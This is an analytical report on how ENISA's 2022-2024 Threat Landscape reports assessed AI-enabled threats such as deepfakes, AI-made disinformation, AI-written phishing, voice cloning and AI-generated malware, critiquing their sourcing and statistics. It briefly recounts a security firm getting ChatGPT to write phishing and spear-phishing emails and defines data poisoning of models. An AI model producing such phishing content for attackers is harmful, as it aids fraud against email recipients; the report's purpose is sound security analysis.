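# ENISA's Threat Landscape reports and AI-enabled threats, 2022 to 2024

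## What are ENISA's Threat Landscape reports, and how do they reach their judgments?

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) works to improve cybersecurity across the EU's member states. The EU set it up in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. ENISA contributes to EU policy, supports certification schemes for digital products and services, and cooperates with national authorities. Since 2013 it has also published the ENISA Threat Landscape, a yearly report on the cyber threats facing Europe.

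The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions cover the years in which generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, became a mass-market product. All three contain statements about attackers using AI. How far readers can rely on those statements depends on how ENISA gathers and grades its evidence.

The reports are more for people who make decisions about security than for people who defend networks. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology* (2022) names three groups of readers: policymakers such as the European Commission, supervisors such as the member states, and implementers such as industry. ENISA wants the reports to inform policy, risk management and the planning of training and exercises. In a policy brief, the think tank interface writes that new laws such as the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act have added to ENISA's workload, and asks whether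 the agency has the resources to cope.

Each edition covers July to June and is published a few months after that period ends. The exact publication dates of the first two editions come from their web pages (ENISA, 2022; ENISA, 2023).

| Edition | Published | Reporting period | Incidents counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 report | 3 November 2022 | July 2021 to June 2022 | No total in the overview chapter |
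| 2023 report | 19 October 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | About 2,580, plus 220 aimed at two or more member states |
| 2024 report | September 2024 (cover date) | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11,079, including 322 aimed at two or more member states |

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to the general public, on 30 November 2022, four weeks after the 2022 report came out and five months after its reporting period ended. The 2023 report is therefore the first that could discuss ChatGPT, which was available for only the last seven months of that report's period.

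### Terms, and AI as tool or target

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model that learns from text. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away information, money or access. Phishing is social engineering by deceptive message. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person or organisation, and vishing is phishing by voice call. Malware is software written to harm a computer system or gain unauthorised use of it. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to seem real, and voice cloning produces audio deepfakes. Cheap fakes are real material relabelled or edited with simple tools, without AI. Attacker capability means what an attacker can do, at what scale, at what cost and with how much skill.

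In 2023, ENISA replaced the term "disinformation" with "information manipulation". The 2022 report had used "disinformation" to mean false or misleading content that someone creates or shares on purpose, as distinct from misinformation, which people pass on by mistake. "Information manipulation" means coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence opinion, most of them legal. The newer definition is based on how the people behind a campaign behave rather than on whether the content is false.

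AI can be an attacker's tool or target, and only its use as a tool is the subject here. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2022* (ENISA, 2022) listed the two as separate trends, one covering AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes and the other covering machine-learning models, which it described as increasingly under attack. Attacks on models include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that it misbehaves, and adversarial attacks, in which an attacker crafts an input that makes an unaltered model err. Both belong with what ENISA calls threats against data, which in the 2022 report include manipulating data to interfere with how systems behave. These attacks are real security problems, but they don't show whether criminals write better phishing emails with a chatbot.

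### From incident list to finished report

ENISA used its July 2022 methodology for all three editions. The short guide to it, *How to map the cybersecurity threat landscape*, lists six steps: direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, dissemination, and feedback. The first four matter most for the AI claims.

"Direction" means deciding what to ask. For each incident, ENISA asks which systems and sectors it hit, where it happened, what impact it had, who carried it out, why, and with which techniques. ENISA does not ask whether the attacker used AI. An analyst could record AI use under techniques if a source mentioned it, but ENISA did not design the incident list to count AI-assisted attacks.

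Throughout the year, ENISA keeps a list of major incidents as they appear in open sources, meaning public material such as news, security companies' reports and attackers' own posts. The methodology also allows for some less public sources, including a commercial threat-intelligence provider and CIRAS, the tool member states use to report incidents. ENISA bases its choice of the main threats and several of its statistics on this list.

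ENISA's staff and outside experts then do desk research. They read news articles, expert opinion, intelligence reports, incident analyses and security research, and cite what they use in footnotes. Because the incident list does not record AI as such, the statements about AI must rely heavily on this reading. ENISA (2023) pointed out in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2023* that many of the reports its researchers read follow the calendar year, while its own reporting period runs from July to June. This mismatch matters for AI because a security company's annual review of 2022 covers just one month in which ChatGPT existed, and such reviews were the newest available when the 2023 reporting period closed.

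The methodology also sets a starting level of confidence for each kind of source. Institutional sources, such as EU bodies and CIRAS, start at high confidence, ENISA's internal sources at medium, and external sources, such as a security company's blog post about criminals using a chatbot, at low. Low confidence means that some information supports a claim, but it probably comes from a single source and has known gaps. High confidence almost never rests on one source. Corroboration can raise confidence in a claim above its starting level.

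Analysts then sort the material into threat groups. The 2022 and 2023 reports have eight:

- ransomware (attackers take control of data or systems and demand payment)
- malware
- social engineering
- threats against data
- denial of service (attackers overload a service until it fails)
- threats to the availability of the internet itself
- disinformation, later information manipulation
- supply chain attacks, which reach a customer through its supplier

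The 2024 report drops internet threats as a group and has no separate chapter on supply chain attacks. One incident can fall into several groups, and some fit none because too little information about them is public. Ransomware and denial of service were the leading threats every year. AI has no group of its own in any edition, so statements about it are spread across the chapters on social engineering, malware and information manipulation, and in the overviews of trends.

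The methodology describes four families of analytical technique, ranging from unaided expert judgement to empirical analysis of data. ENISA relied on expert judgement and structured analytical techniques, which are set procedures for laying out an argument so that colleagues can criticise it. Its findings on trends are therefore the considered opinions of well-read experts rather than statistical estimates.

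Outside experts review the draft. In March 2021 ENISA (2021) advertised for members of an ad hoc working group on cyber threat landscapes, generally limited to fifteen people from public bodies, industry and academia. The group was to meet at least four times a year, advise on the choice of top threats and review ENISA's drafts. It validated the 2022 and 2023 reports alongside the National Liaison Officers, who link the agency to the member states. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2024*, ENISA (2024) credited the liaison officers and its Advisory Group but named no working group. The group's original term was two years, with a possible extension, so its mandate may have run out.

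The methodology defines validation as review, feedback, commenting and fine-tuning, which is weaker than the word suggests. A reviewer who knows the field will catch a claim that looks wrong, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to trace a plausible claim back to its original source. The 2023 and 2024 chapters on information manipulation had an extra check, because the EU's diplomatic service supplied data and revised the text.

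### How ENISA expresses likelihood

In all three reports, ENISA says that it separates what its sources report from its own assessments, and that it expresses those assessments in estimative language, which uses fixed words for probability. The reports refer to a word list from MISP, an open-source platform that security teams use to share information about threats.

*Automation and Estimative Language in Information Exchange* (Dulaunoy, 2017) explains that the MISP developers took the list from *ICD 203*, a US intelligence directive that has analysts choose from seven terms: almost no chance, very unlikely, unlikely, roughly even chance, likely, very likely, and almost certain. Each term stands for a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means 80 to 95%. The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which concerns how good the grounds for the estimate are, so an analyst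 can think an event very likely and still have thin evidence for it.

It is not always easy to tell ENISA's own assessments from those of its sources. In the overview chapter of the 2022 report, ENISA wrote that states "will very likely adapt" to the conditions the war in Ukraine had created. "Very likely" is a term from the ladder, so it should mark ENISA's own judgement. But the sentence has a footnote to a blog post by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so a reader cannot tell whose estimate it is.

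Other sentences use no term from the ladder. The 2022 report's key trend on AI-enabled disinformation is that bots posing as people "can easily disrupt" public consultations on new rules by flooding government agencies with fake comments. "Can" means that this is possible, but does not indicate how likely it is or whether anyone had done it during the reporting period. It helps to check whether each AI claim in these reports is an event that a source reported, ENISA's own estimate, or a possibility.

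### Incident counts and reporting bias

ENISA acknowledges the weakness of counting incidents from public material. Its 2022 report attributed a drop in incidents from 2021 partly to late reporting and partly to its reliance on open sources, which "might inadvertently introduce bias". When the numbers were rising a year later, ENISA cautioned that more reports do not necessarily mean more attacks. Press attention to a subject makes more incidents public, and attackers sometimes claim victims they have barely affected. ENISA repeated the warning in 2024.

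The counts themselves show why the warning is needed. Taken at face value, the total went from about 2,800 in the 2023 report to 11,079 in the 2024 report, almost a fourfold rise in one year. The two figures probably do not measure the same thing. Theocharidou (2024), in *ENISA's Threat Landscape 2024*, a slide presentation by one of the report's editors, splits the incidents of the 2024 period as follows:

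| Half-year | Global | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2023 | 2,239 | 2,360 |
| January to June 2024 | 2,491 | 2,945 |

"Global" must mean outside the EU here, as it does in the reports, because the global figures are smaller than the EU ones. The EU incidents then total 5,305, less than half of the published 11,079, so the published total must include a large number from elsewhere. The four figures add up to 10,035, which leaves about a thousand incidents unexplained. The 2023 count appears in a section on EU threats, next to a chart of EU events. If it covers only the EU, the EU count nearly doubled, from about 2,800 to 5,305.

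Even that rise may partly reflect better collection. In the 2023 report, ENISA said it expected to observe more incidents as its intelligence capabilities improved. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (ENISA, 2025) drew on fewer incidents, nearly 4,900 that were "selected and curated". The agency had changed how it works, so the lower count doesn't show that attacks on Europe had halved. Its updated methodology of August 2025 (ENISA, 2025) describes daily collection by its own analysts, a score for each event's relevance to the EU, and a two-part grade for the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information. The 2022 to 2024 editions came before those changes, and comparisons with later reports have to allow for them.

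ENISA's judgements of impact are even less certain. In 2022 it sorted the effects of incidents into five types (reputational, digital, economic, physical and social) and rated each as high, medium, low or unknown. In most cases the rating was "unknown", because victims did not know the impact or would not disclose it. The 2023 report added psychological impact as a sixth type. In both years ENISA acknowledged that the ratings involve assumptions and "a certain degree of subjectivity". In 2023 it also noted that incidents were rarely rated as having no impact, and suggested that the press or the victims may exaggerate. The overview chapter of the 2024 report has no impact assessment.

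Open sources also leave out what victims don't disclose. In 2024 ENISA excluded malicious insiders from its main categories of attacker because so few cases become public, but said this did not make the risk any smaller. AI use is even harder to count. A company that discloses a phishing attack may be unable to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email, so ENISA may list the incident without recording that AI was used. AI use can also be overcounted if a security company or journalist attributes an attack to AI on weak evidence and the claim enters the literature that ENISA's researchers read.

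## What did the reports say about deepfakes and AI-made disinformation?

ENISA made its strongest claims about AI and disinformation in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In 2024, when generative AI was widely used, it judged that AI still had a limited effect on information manipulation.

### 2022: forecasts and two fake videos

In the 2022 report, ENISA wrote that AI could make the future supply of disinformation "infinite". The idea is mainly about cost. A propagandist who pays people to write posts can publish only as much as those people can write, and a program that produces fluent text removes that limit. In support, ENISA cited two works about what AI would make possible: a 2020 essay in *The Atlantic* by Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, and *The Coming AI Hackers*, a paper by the security technologist Bruce Schneier.

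The warning about bots flooding public consultations also comes from *The Coming AI Hackers*. ENISA referred to the "notice-and-comment" process, in which a US federal agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before making it final. EU institutions hold consultations too, so the same attack could happen in Europe. But ENISA did not name any consultation that AI-driven bots had disrupted.

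ENISA also wrote that simple tools now let attackers make audio, video, images and text "almost impossible to distinguish from real content". It gave no footnote for this claim, and the chapter's best-known examples don't support it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, fake videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy spread online, with messages that suited their opponents. ENISA's source was a fact check by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, so journalists had already identified the videos as fakes. Other fakes may have been harder to spot, since any that fooled everyone would not have been identified. ENISA didn't cite the evidence its claim needed, which is a test of how well people or software tell fakes from real recordings.

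Based on these videos, ENISA wrote that AI-enabled disinformation "took an important role in the war". It gave no audience figures and no evidence that the videos had changed what soldiers or civilians did. Much of the wartime disinformation in the same chapter, such as the false story that Ukraine was preparing to attack the Donbas, needed no AI. ENISA also cited Maria Avdeeva, a Ukrainian researcher, who described an approach that favoured quantity over quality and aimed to exhaust people's ability to recognise facts. Propagandists were therefore already flooding the public with false material before text generators became widely available.

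Sophos, a security company, reported that in 2021 attackers without expert skills used generative adversarial networks to spread disinformation and create fake social media profiles. This technique trains one model to make images and another to pick out the fakes, which pushes the first to make more realistic ones. An invented face is useful on a fake profile because nobody can trace it to a stolen photograph. ENISA also repeated a figure from Microsoft that over 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic, so few could have been political.

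The chapter describes the liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron for the benefit that dishonest people gain from the public's knowledge that deepfakes exist. Suppose a genuine recording shows a minister taking a bribe. If voters know that software can fake such a recording, the minister can call it a deepfake and some will believe the claim. The excuse becomes more plausible as people hear more about deepfakes.

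ENISA called the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence as fake, a major risk but described no case of it. Its incident list probably wouldn't include one, because a false denial is not a cyberattack. Warnings from agencies such as ENISA also make these denials more believable if they exaggerate how hard fakes are to detect.

### 2023: what AI might change, and what the incidents showed

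In the 2023 report, ENISA set out the potential effects of AI in a chart with three parts: the actors who run a campaign, their behaviour, and the content they spread. It adapted the chart from *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and colleagues, and added points from other sources, including Europol and the testimony of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to the US Congress. DiResta, whose thinking the 2022 report also drew on, co-wrote the paper.

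Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change each part of a campaign:

- Actors: when propaganda becomes cheaper to write, groups that could not afford a staff of writers can run campaigns, and firms that sell influence for hire can offer more.
- Behaviour: campaigns can grow, and propagandists can try tactics that used to cost too much, such as chatbots that argue with one person at a time.
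- Content: messages can read more naturally in a language the propagandist speaks badly. A model can also word every post differently, which defeats investigators who search for copied text.

ENISA found little in the incidents it studied to confirm these forecasts. Fake accounts and bots were common, but propagandists had used both for years. The supposedly leaked documents and images seemed to be cheap fakes, although ENISA could not rule out some use of AI. It concluded that the incidents had "not revealed sufficient information to assess conclusively" whether AI misuse on an "exponential scale" had materialised.

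This uncertainty comes partly from how ENISA collected its incidents. Most came from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, and a filter then selected those containing cybersecurity keywords such as "phishing" and "defacement". Most of the incidents had known or suspected links to Russia's war against Ukraine. The filter might have excluded a network of accounts that posted chatbot-written articles without hacking anyone.

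The campaign that ENISA described at greatest length relied on older methods, and ENISA mentioned no use of AI in it. Between June 2022 and May 2023, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, observed the registration of 355 domain names imitating media outlets in France and nine other states. Networks of fake accounts spread links to these sites, which sent visitors to different content depending on their location.

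The report's most striking AI example was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter in May 2023. ENISA wrote that the image influenced stock markets, and took it as evidence of the power of a deepfake "on a large scale". It didn't say how much the market moved or for how long, and a single still image is weak evidence about scale. The Euronews story that ENISA cited was about verified accounts spreading the image, and such accounts could also have made a picture produced with ordinary editing software seem credible.

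ENISA reported that some experts thought false content itself might not be the main problem, because people had learned to distrust edited photographs and could learn to distrust AI images too. ENISA was still worried about the speed and volume at which attackers could now produce and spread such material.

### The warning about the 2024 European elections

ENISA headlined its press release for the 2023 report *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*, although the report's own chapter on information manipulation had not established a rise. In the body of the release, ENISA wrote more carefully of the "potential misuse" of chatbots and the need for vigilance. It added that some older techniques took much less effort and still worked very well. Its examples were manipulated search results and malicious advertising, which cybercriminals use more than political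 propagandists do.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Warns of Rising AI Manipulation Ahead of Upcoming European Elections* described malicious use of chatbots and AI-enabled manipulation as a key threat before the European elections. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by The Independent that AI-enabled disinformation "is a big threat". He said national cybersecurity agencies had stressed this too.

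The Wilson Center, an American research institute, reported that a recording of the liberal candidate Michal Šimečka, probably an audio deepfake, spread on social media around Slovakia's 2023 election. Before the European vote, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, rated the risks in *Systemic Vulnerabilities, MIL, Disinformation Threats* (2024). It rated AI-generated disinformation a medium-high risk, below coordinated operations to amplify disinformation, which it rated high.

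The elections took place from 6 to 9 June 2024. ENISA wrote in its 2024 report that no major disruption from information manipulation had been registered. It cited an EDMO article whose title said that the battle against disinformation was won but the war of attrition was far from over. EDMO had expected trouble, so its favourable verdict carries some weight. The attacks ENISA mentioned were conventional. Pro-Russian hacktivists, including the group NoName057, claimed to have overloaded internet infrastructure in the EU during the voting period.

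This is weak evidence about AI, because a deepfake could mislead some voters in one country without causing a "major disruption", and ENISA gave no count of AI-made material in the campaign. Preparation may also have helped keep the election quiet despite a real risk. The European Commission describes a rapid response system that let fact-checkers and civil society groups alert online platforms to content that threatened the election.

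Even so, the headline was a poor summary of the report. ENISA had grounds to warn that AI might threaten the elections, but it lacked the evidence to announce that AI-enabled manipulation was rising, and its later account of the vote didn't provide that evidence.

### 2024: AI in use, on a limited scale

In the 2024 report, ENISA returned to the three parts of its 2023 chart and described what it had seen of each.

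| Part of a campaign | Forecast | What ENISA reported in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actors | More groups can afford propaganda | Some groups were experimenting, with disputed results |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns and new tactics | AI helped to spread content, but to an unclear extent |
| Content | More natural text that is harder to trace | The most extensive use, with AI-made text, audio, images and video |

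The section's title says that AI's impact "remains limited (for now)". ENISA considered AI use "non-negligible" and probably growing, but wrote that not all the predicted consequences had occurred yet. This judgement is more useful than the 2022 claims because ENISA linked it to particular cases.

Several of the reported cases involved states or their supporters. Chinese operations tested AI-made news presenters and used large language models to write social media posts in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Deepfake videos of Ukraine's then commander-in-chief appeared in November 2023. OpenAI reported that malicious users had asked its models to debug code, give advice on social media analysis and create fake engagement, meaning comments or reactions that make a post look popular. These last uses are mostly routine tasks for propagandists. They save time, but OpenAI's examples don't show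 that the resulting campaigns persuaded more people.

The clearest sign of growth is a count by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. ENISA cited NewsGuard's count of unreliable AI-generated news sites as over 350 in 2023 and over 1,000 in its 2024 report. This near tripling in about a year fits the forecast that more text would be published as it became easier to produce. But the count doesn't show how many people read the sites, or whether their owners want to influence opinion or earn money from advertising.

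ENISA's incident data are more ambiguous. In its 2023 report, ENISA classed 27% of the hacking-related tactics it identified in information manipulation as "impact", which here mostly meant tampering with existing material. In the 2024 report, the share was 14%. ENISA suggested that attackers were now impersonating real organisations and creating content from scratch instead of reframing genuine content. Generative AI would make that easier, and such a shift would mean fewer cheap fakes. But ENISA didn't attribute the change to AI. It had also refined its method between editions, so it advised readers to treat the percentages as rough trends.

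The sample had the same limitations as before. The EEAS again supplied most of the incidents, which were again selected with cybersecurity keywords, and most had suspected Russian links. Such a sample can miss cases like the Slovak recording, which spread during the 2024 report's reporting period and involved an election in an EU member state. The report's chapter on information manipulation doesn't mention the recording. The national election case that ENISA described there was Polish and concerned photos and videos of a candidate that hackers had apparently stolen. A fake recording posted on social media involves no hacking, so a search for cybersecurity terms could easily miss it.

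ENISA therefore relied heavily on outside sources for its information on AI, such as OpenAI, NewsGuard and press reports, which also have gaps. For example, OpenAI can observe how people use its own services, but not what a propagandist does with a model downloaded to a private computer. "Limited" fairly describes the AI use that ENISA could see, but the true amount was probably higher.

### Later reports on information manipulation

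In the 2025 report, ENISA called AI "a defining element of the threat landscape". The supporting claims in the report's summary are about phishing and other social engineering, and the summary doesn't mention information manipulation. ENISA therefore may not have been reversing its 2024 judgement.

The 2025 incidents are also not enough to determine whether AI's role in information manipulation had grown. The EEAS again supplied the incidents, and this time all of them had a suspected link to Russia. ENISA warned that they were illustrative and that readers should not draw conclusions about general trends from them. The same warning would have applied to the 2023 and 2024 editions, whose samples also leaned heavily towards Russia.

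CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, later described attackers increasingly using AI, including for deepfakes of officials. It also records attackers targeting eight national elections in the EU and neighbouring countries. CERT-EU lists the deepfakes with voice cloning and personalised phishing, so attackers may have aimed some of the deepfakes at staff rather than voters.

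EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) titles its section on AI in Chinese operations "Cheap and Fast". FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference, the EU's name for such campaigns from abroad. The title presents cost and speed as AI's advantages, much as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. ENISA had noted Chinese experiments with AI in 2024, but its sample for 2025 was all Russian, so it could not show whether they had become routine.

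## What did the reports say about AI in phishing, voice fraud and malware?

ENISA had better evidence on AI in fraud in 2024 than in 2023, including a video-call fraud that cost a company $25 million. Its evidence on AI-written phishing and malware remained limited. In 2025, it published an 80% figure in two versions with different meanings.

In the summary of its 2022 report, ENISA did not connect AI with phishing or malware. Phishing was already the most common way attackers got into victims' systems. ENISA attributed its rise to user fatigue and to more sophisticated, better-targeted messages. Criminals were also using the war in Ukraine as a lure, as they had used the pandemic.

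A year later, the chapter on social engineering included a section titled "The potential use of AI for social engineering". Despite the word "potential", ENISA wrote that it had "observed" strong AI influence in three areas: phishing messages, deepfakes (mainly cloned voices) and data mining. The evidence ranges from a researchers' demonstration to a real theft.

### Phishing messages and data mining

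Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the security company Check Point got it to write both simple phishing emails and spear-phishing messages built around files with macros (small programs inside Office documents). ENISA thought the main benefit for attackers was that AI could write spear-phishing emails on demand for a wide range of organisations. Without AI, someone has to write each tailored message, so attackers have reason to save spear-phishing for valuable targets.

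Check Point showed in 2022 that ChatGPT could write phishing emails, but not that criminals were sending emails written by ChatGPT or that recipients believed them. Malicious macros were also becoming a less common method of attack. Microsoft began blocking macros in downloaded files by default in July 2022, and the same chapter of the 2023 report describes attackers moving to other file types.

ENISA also cited a March 2023 warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that criminals might use ChatGPT, and a prediction from the research firm Gartner that AI-enabled fraud would change how attackers could reach companies.

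The evidence on data mining was weaker still. ENISA wrote that attackers were using AI to pick targets and work out the best approach to each, but it cited only a company blog and a news site, and described no case. In the 2024 report, ENISA cited the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, for growing evidence that criminals combine stolen personal data with generative AI, but again described no attack. The claim is plausible, since a chatbot can use a stolen record of someone's employer and bank to write a convincing message.

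Much phishing was cheap and easy before chatbots. The 2023 report describes phishing kits (email templates and fake websites) on sale for $40. The usual lures were generic purchase orders, delivery notices and bank payments. A criminal who sends the same delivery notice to 100,000 people needs only one good message, so a chatbot saves little work. It should help more with spear-phishing, or with writing in a language the criminal speaks badly.

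### Darktrace's 135% rise

The only figure in the 2023 section that seems to measure AI-written phishing comes from Darktrace, a company that sells email security. Darktrace reported that "novel social engineering attacks" rose by 135% from January to February 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. According to ENISA, these attacks used sophisticated language, with more text, more punctuation and longer sentences. ENISA wrote that the trend suggested generative AI was helping attackers write targeted messages quickly and in bulk.

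Darktrace was therefore counting messages with a certain style, and inferred from the style and timing that AI had a part in them. A rise of 135% means there were 235 such attacks in February for every 100 in January. ENISA gave no underlying numbers, so the rise could be from 20,000 attacks to 47,000, or from 20 to 47, which one gang could account for.

The timing is a poor test of ChatGPT's effect because the chatbot was already available to criminals throughout both months. Comparing months before and after its release would have been more informative. It would also help to know how much the count usually changes from month to month, since a rise of 135% is unremarkable if the count often doubles and then falls back.

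Two methods that ENISA described elsewhere in the same chapter could also explain the style, and neither needs AI. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. This fraud depends on persuasive text, and the security company Trellix detected 64% more of it at the end of 2022 than in the previous quarter. In thread hijacking, criminals reply within a stolen email conversation. These emails would look unusually long if Darktrace's software counted the quoted conversation as part of the message.

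Total phishing doesn't closely follow the spread of ChatGPT either. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted attacks as follows, according to the 2023 and 2024 reports:

| Quarter | Phishing attacks |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| October to December 2022 | 1,350,037 |
| January to March 2023 | 1.6 million |
| January to March 2024 | Just under 1 million |

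The first of these totals was a record, set before ChatGPT existed. By early 2024 far more people were using chatbots, but the count had fallen by almost 40% in a year. Darktrace could still be right, because AI could make messages better while their number falls. AI may well have written some of the emails that Darktrace counted. Darktrace would have needed to show this with a test that recognises AI-written text with a known error rate, or with records from the company that runs the chatbot.

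### Chatbots and FraudGPT in the 2024 report

In 2024, ENISA cited OpenAI and Microsoft as finding that Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese state groups were using large language models for tasks including help with phishing and scripts. This is much better evidence of AI use than the style of an email, but it does not show whether the resulting messages worked better than the groups' earlier ones.

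ENISA wrote that ordinary criminals had "enlisted ChatGPT and similar tools to co-author" fraudulent messages. It added that researchers had uncovered tools designed to write scam emails, such as FraudGPT. Neither statement has its own footnote.

ENISA's text establishes that researchers found FraudGPT, but not that it worked well or had harmed anyone. An advertisement for such a tool shows that the seller expects demand. A buyer can test whether the tool writes better scams than an ordinary chatbot, but to show that it has harmed anyone, an investigator must connect it to a real attack. Sellers of criminal software have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and their customers are unlikely to report them to the police.

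ENISA was less careful in the report's list of key trends, where it wrote that attackers "used tools such as FraudGPT". Slides on the 2024 report, on the website of the Finnish communications agency Traficom, go further and describe "AI-powered phishing campaigns" that use such tools. Researchers had found FraudGPT, but the body of the report describes no campaign that used it.

Some of the AI-related fraud in the 2024 report used AI only as bait, much as earlier fraud had used the pandemic. Criminals tricked ChatGPT users into giving up their passwords and advertised fake AI services on Facebook.

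ENISA concluded that phishing was declining overall, though it acknowledged that its sources did not all agree. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, found that 22% of the intrusions it investigated in 2022 began with phishing, compared with 17% in 2023. Business email compromise, in contrast, rose sharply. Better writing would help the fraudsters, but ENISA attributed the persistence of this fraud to its simplicity and effectiveness, not to AI.

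### Cloned voices and fake video calls

To clone a voice, a criminal needs a recording of the person, perhaps from a video on YouTube or TikTok. Software then produces new speech in that voice. ENISA wrote in 2023 that a few seconds of audio could be enough for a reasonable fake.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had warned of callers who pretend to be a relative in trouble, for example in jail and in need of money for a lawyer. In one case, a mother heard what seemed to be her daughter crying that kidnappers had taken her, and the caller demanded a ransom. It is hard to know how many such calls involve AI, because a frightened parent may not be able to tell a cloned voice from an actor's, and usually no recording exists for an expert to examine.

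The 2023 report's example of voice fraud against a business dates from 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, ENISA described how criminals used voice cloning to imitate a chief executive on the phone and persuaded the head of a UK company to transfer $243,000. ENISA called the case very rare for its time and expected a "spike in similar attacks".

Live video was harder to fake. The FBI had seen people use real-time deepfakes in interviews for jobs that would give them access to personal and financial data. ENISA reported that most of these attempts failed because the tools were not good enough, but it expected that they soon would be. This is one of its more useful forecasts because ENISA could check it in a later edition.

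In its 2024 report, ENISA described a rise in US scams in which callers pose as government officials. The FBI received more than 14,000 complaints about them in 2023, up 63%, and victims lost almost $400 million. ENISA noted that people were still making these calls themselves, though synthetic voices could one day automate the work. It also pointed out that no one publishes consolidated figures for such scams in Europe, so a rise there could go unnoticed.

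The best evidence of AI-enabled fraud in the three reports is a video case, because the victim and the loss are known and the fake video was central to the fraud. A finance worker at the British engineering company Arup transferred $25 million after joining a video call on which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. ENISA cited CNN, which had named the company.

ENISA contrasted the case with its remark a year earlier that real-time deepfakes were not good enough. It isn't clear that the forecast had come true, because ENISA did not say whether the fake colleagues responded live or the criminals played prepared video. Prepared video is easier to make and would not show that real-time deepfakes had become good enough. The fraud worked either way, and ENISA called it the first incident with convincing synthetic video. It judged that the overall impact of AI was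 "still limited", which is a fair conclusion to draw from one very expensive case.

Later evidence suggests that voice fraud has grown. CERT-EU found that spear-phishing by email fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to break into EU institutions in 2025, while voice phishing became more prominent. In one campaign, attackers phoned employees at more than 90 organisations worldwide. CERT-EU's summary of the year listed voice phishing and AI-generated deepfakes as separate methods that had both gained ground. More voice phishing doesn't have to mean more cloned voices, since a persuasive caller can claim to be from the IT department without using one.

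### AI-written malware

The claims about malware are the weakest. In the 2024 report, ENISA wrote that researchers had identified incidents in which attackers used scripts "likely generated by large language models". The scripts were for PowerShell, a tool for automating tasks on Windows computers. ENISA's source was an article by the security company Proofpoint about one group's attack on German organisations with Rhadamanthys, malware that steals passwords and other data. AI may have written a script used in that attack, which is much less than inventing a new kind of malware. In its list of key trends, ENISA left out "likely" and presented AI-written scripts as a fact.

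ENISA made a much bolder claim in the chapter on threats to data, writing that hackers were using generative AI to create new ransomware and other malware. It cited an October 2023 article from the Forbes Technology Council, where technology executives publish their opinions. The article's web address refers to generative AI as the "next" weapon for attackers. An opinion article is weak evidence of what hackers are already doing, and ENISA gave no example.

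The report's chapter on malware doesn't support the claim either. The common information stealers it lists include Agent Tesla, from 2014, and RedLine, from 2020, both older than ChatGPT. Criminals who can rent working malware have less need to write their own with a chatbot.

ENISA mentions AI in that chapter only in connection with GoldPickaxe, malware that infects phones and steals facial recognition data. It wrote there that the malware could make deepfake videos from the stolen data. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that the criminals made the deepfakes with AI face-swapping services. In this second account, which cites the security company Group-IB, the malware only steals the data, and the criminals then use AI to impersonate the victim. If that account is right, GoldPickaxe is an example of deepfake fraud rather than AI-written malware.

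### The 80% figure

In 2025, ENISA was much more definite about AI in phishing. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quotes the report's statement that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 were "using AI to some extent". ENISA changed the claim in its press release and repeated the new wording on an awareness page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* also used the changed version.

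| Where the figure appears | What the 80% is a share of | What AI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 report, as quoted by Security Affairs | Phishing emails identified in about six months | Contributed "to some extent" |
| ENISA awareness page | Observed social engineering activity worldwide | Supported phishing campaigns |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Social engineering activity worldwide | "Powered" phishing |

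These claims differ because social engineering includes phone calls and text messages as well as phishing emails. If 600 of 1,000 social engineering attempts were phishing emails, and AI contributed to 80% of those emails, it would have contributed to 480 attempts, or 48% of the total. For the press release's version to be true, AI would have to have contributed to more than 800.

ENISA wrote "reportedly" in both versions, so the figure came from another source. That source is probably KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. In March 2025 KnowBe4 reported that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed over almost exactly the same months showed some use of AI. If that is the source, the figure describes one company's sample, not phishing emails worldwide.

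"To some extent" is also broad enough to cover an email that a chatbot wrote entirely or one in which it corrected two sentences. Like Darktrace's count, the figure depends on how the analysts recognised AI. It is good reason to think that AI had become common in phishing by early 2025, but it doesn't measure whether the emails had become more successful.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports ENISA's finding that phishing accounted for 60% of observed intrusions. Multiplying this figure by the 80% would not give the share of intrusions that involved AI, because the 80% is a share of emails identified as phishing, including many that presumably fooled nobody. The emails that succeeded may have used AI more or less often than the rest.

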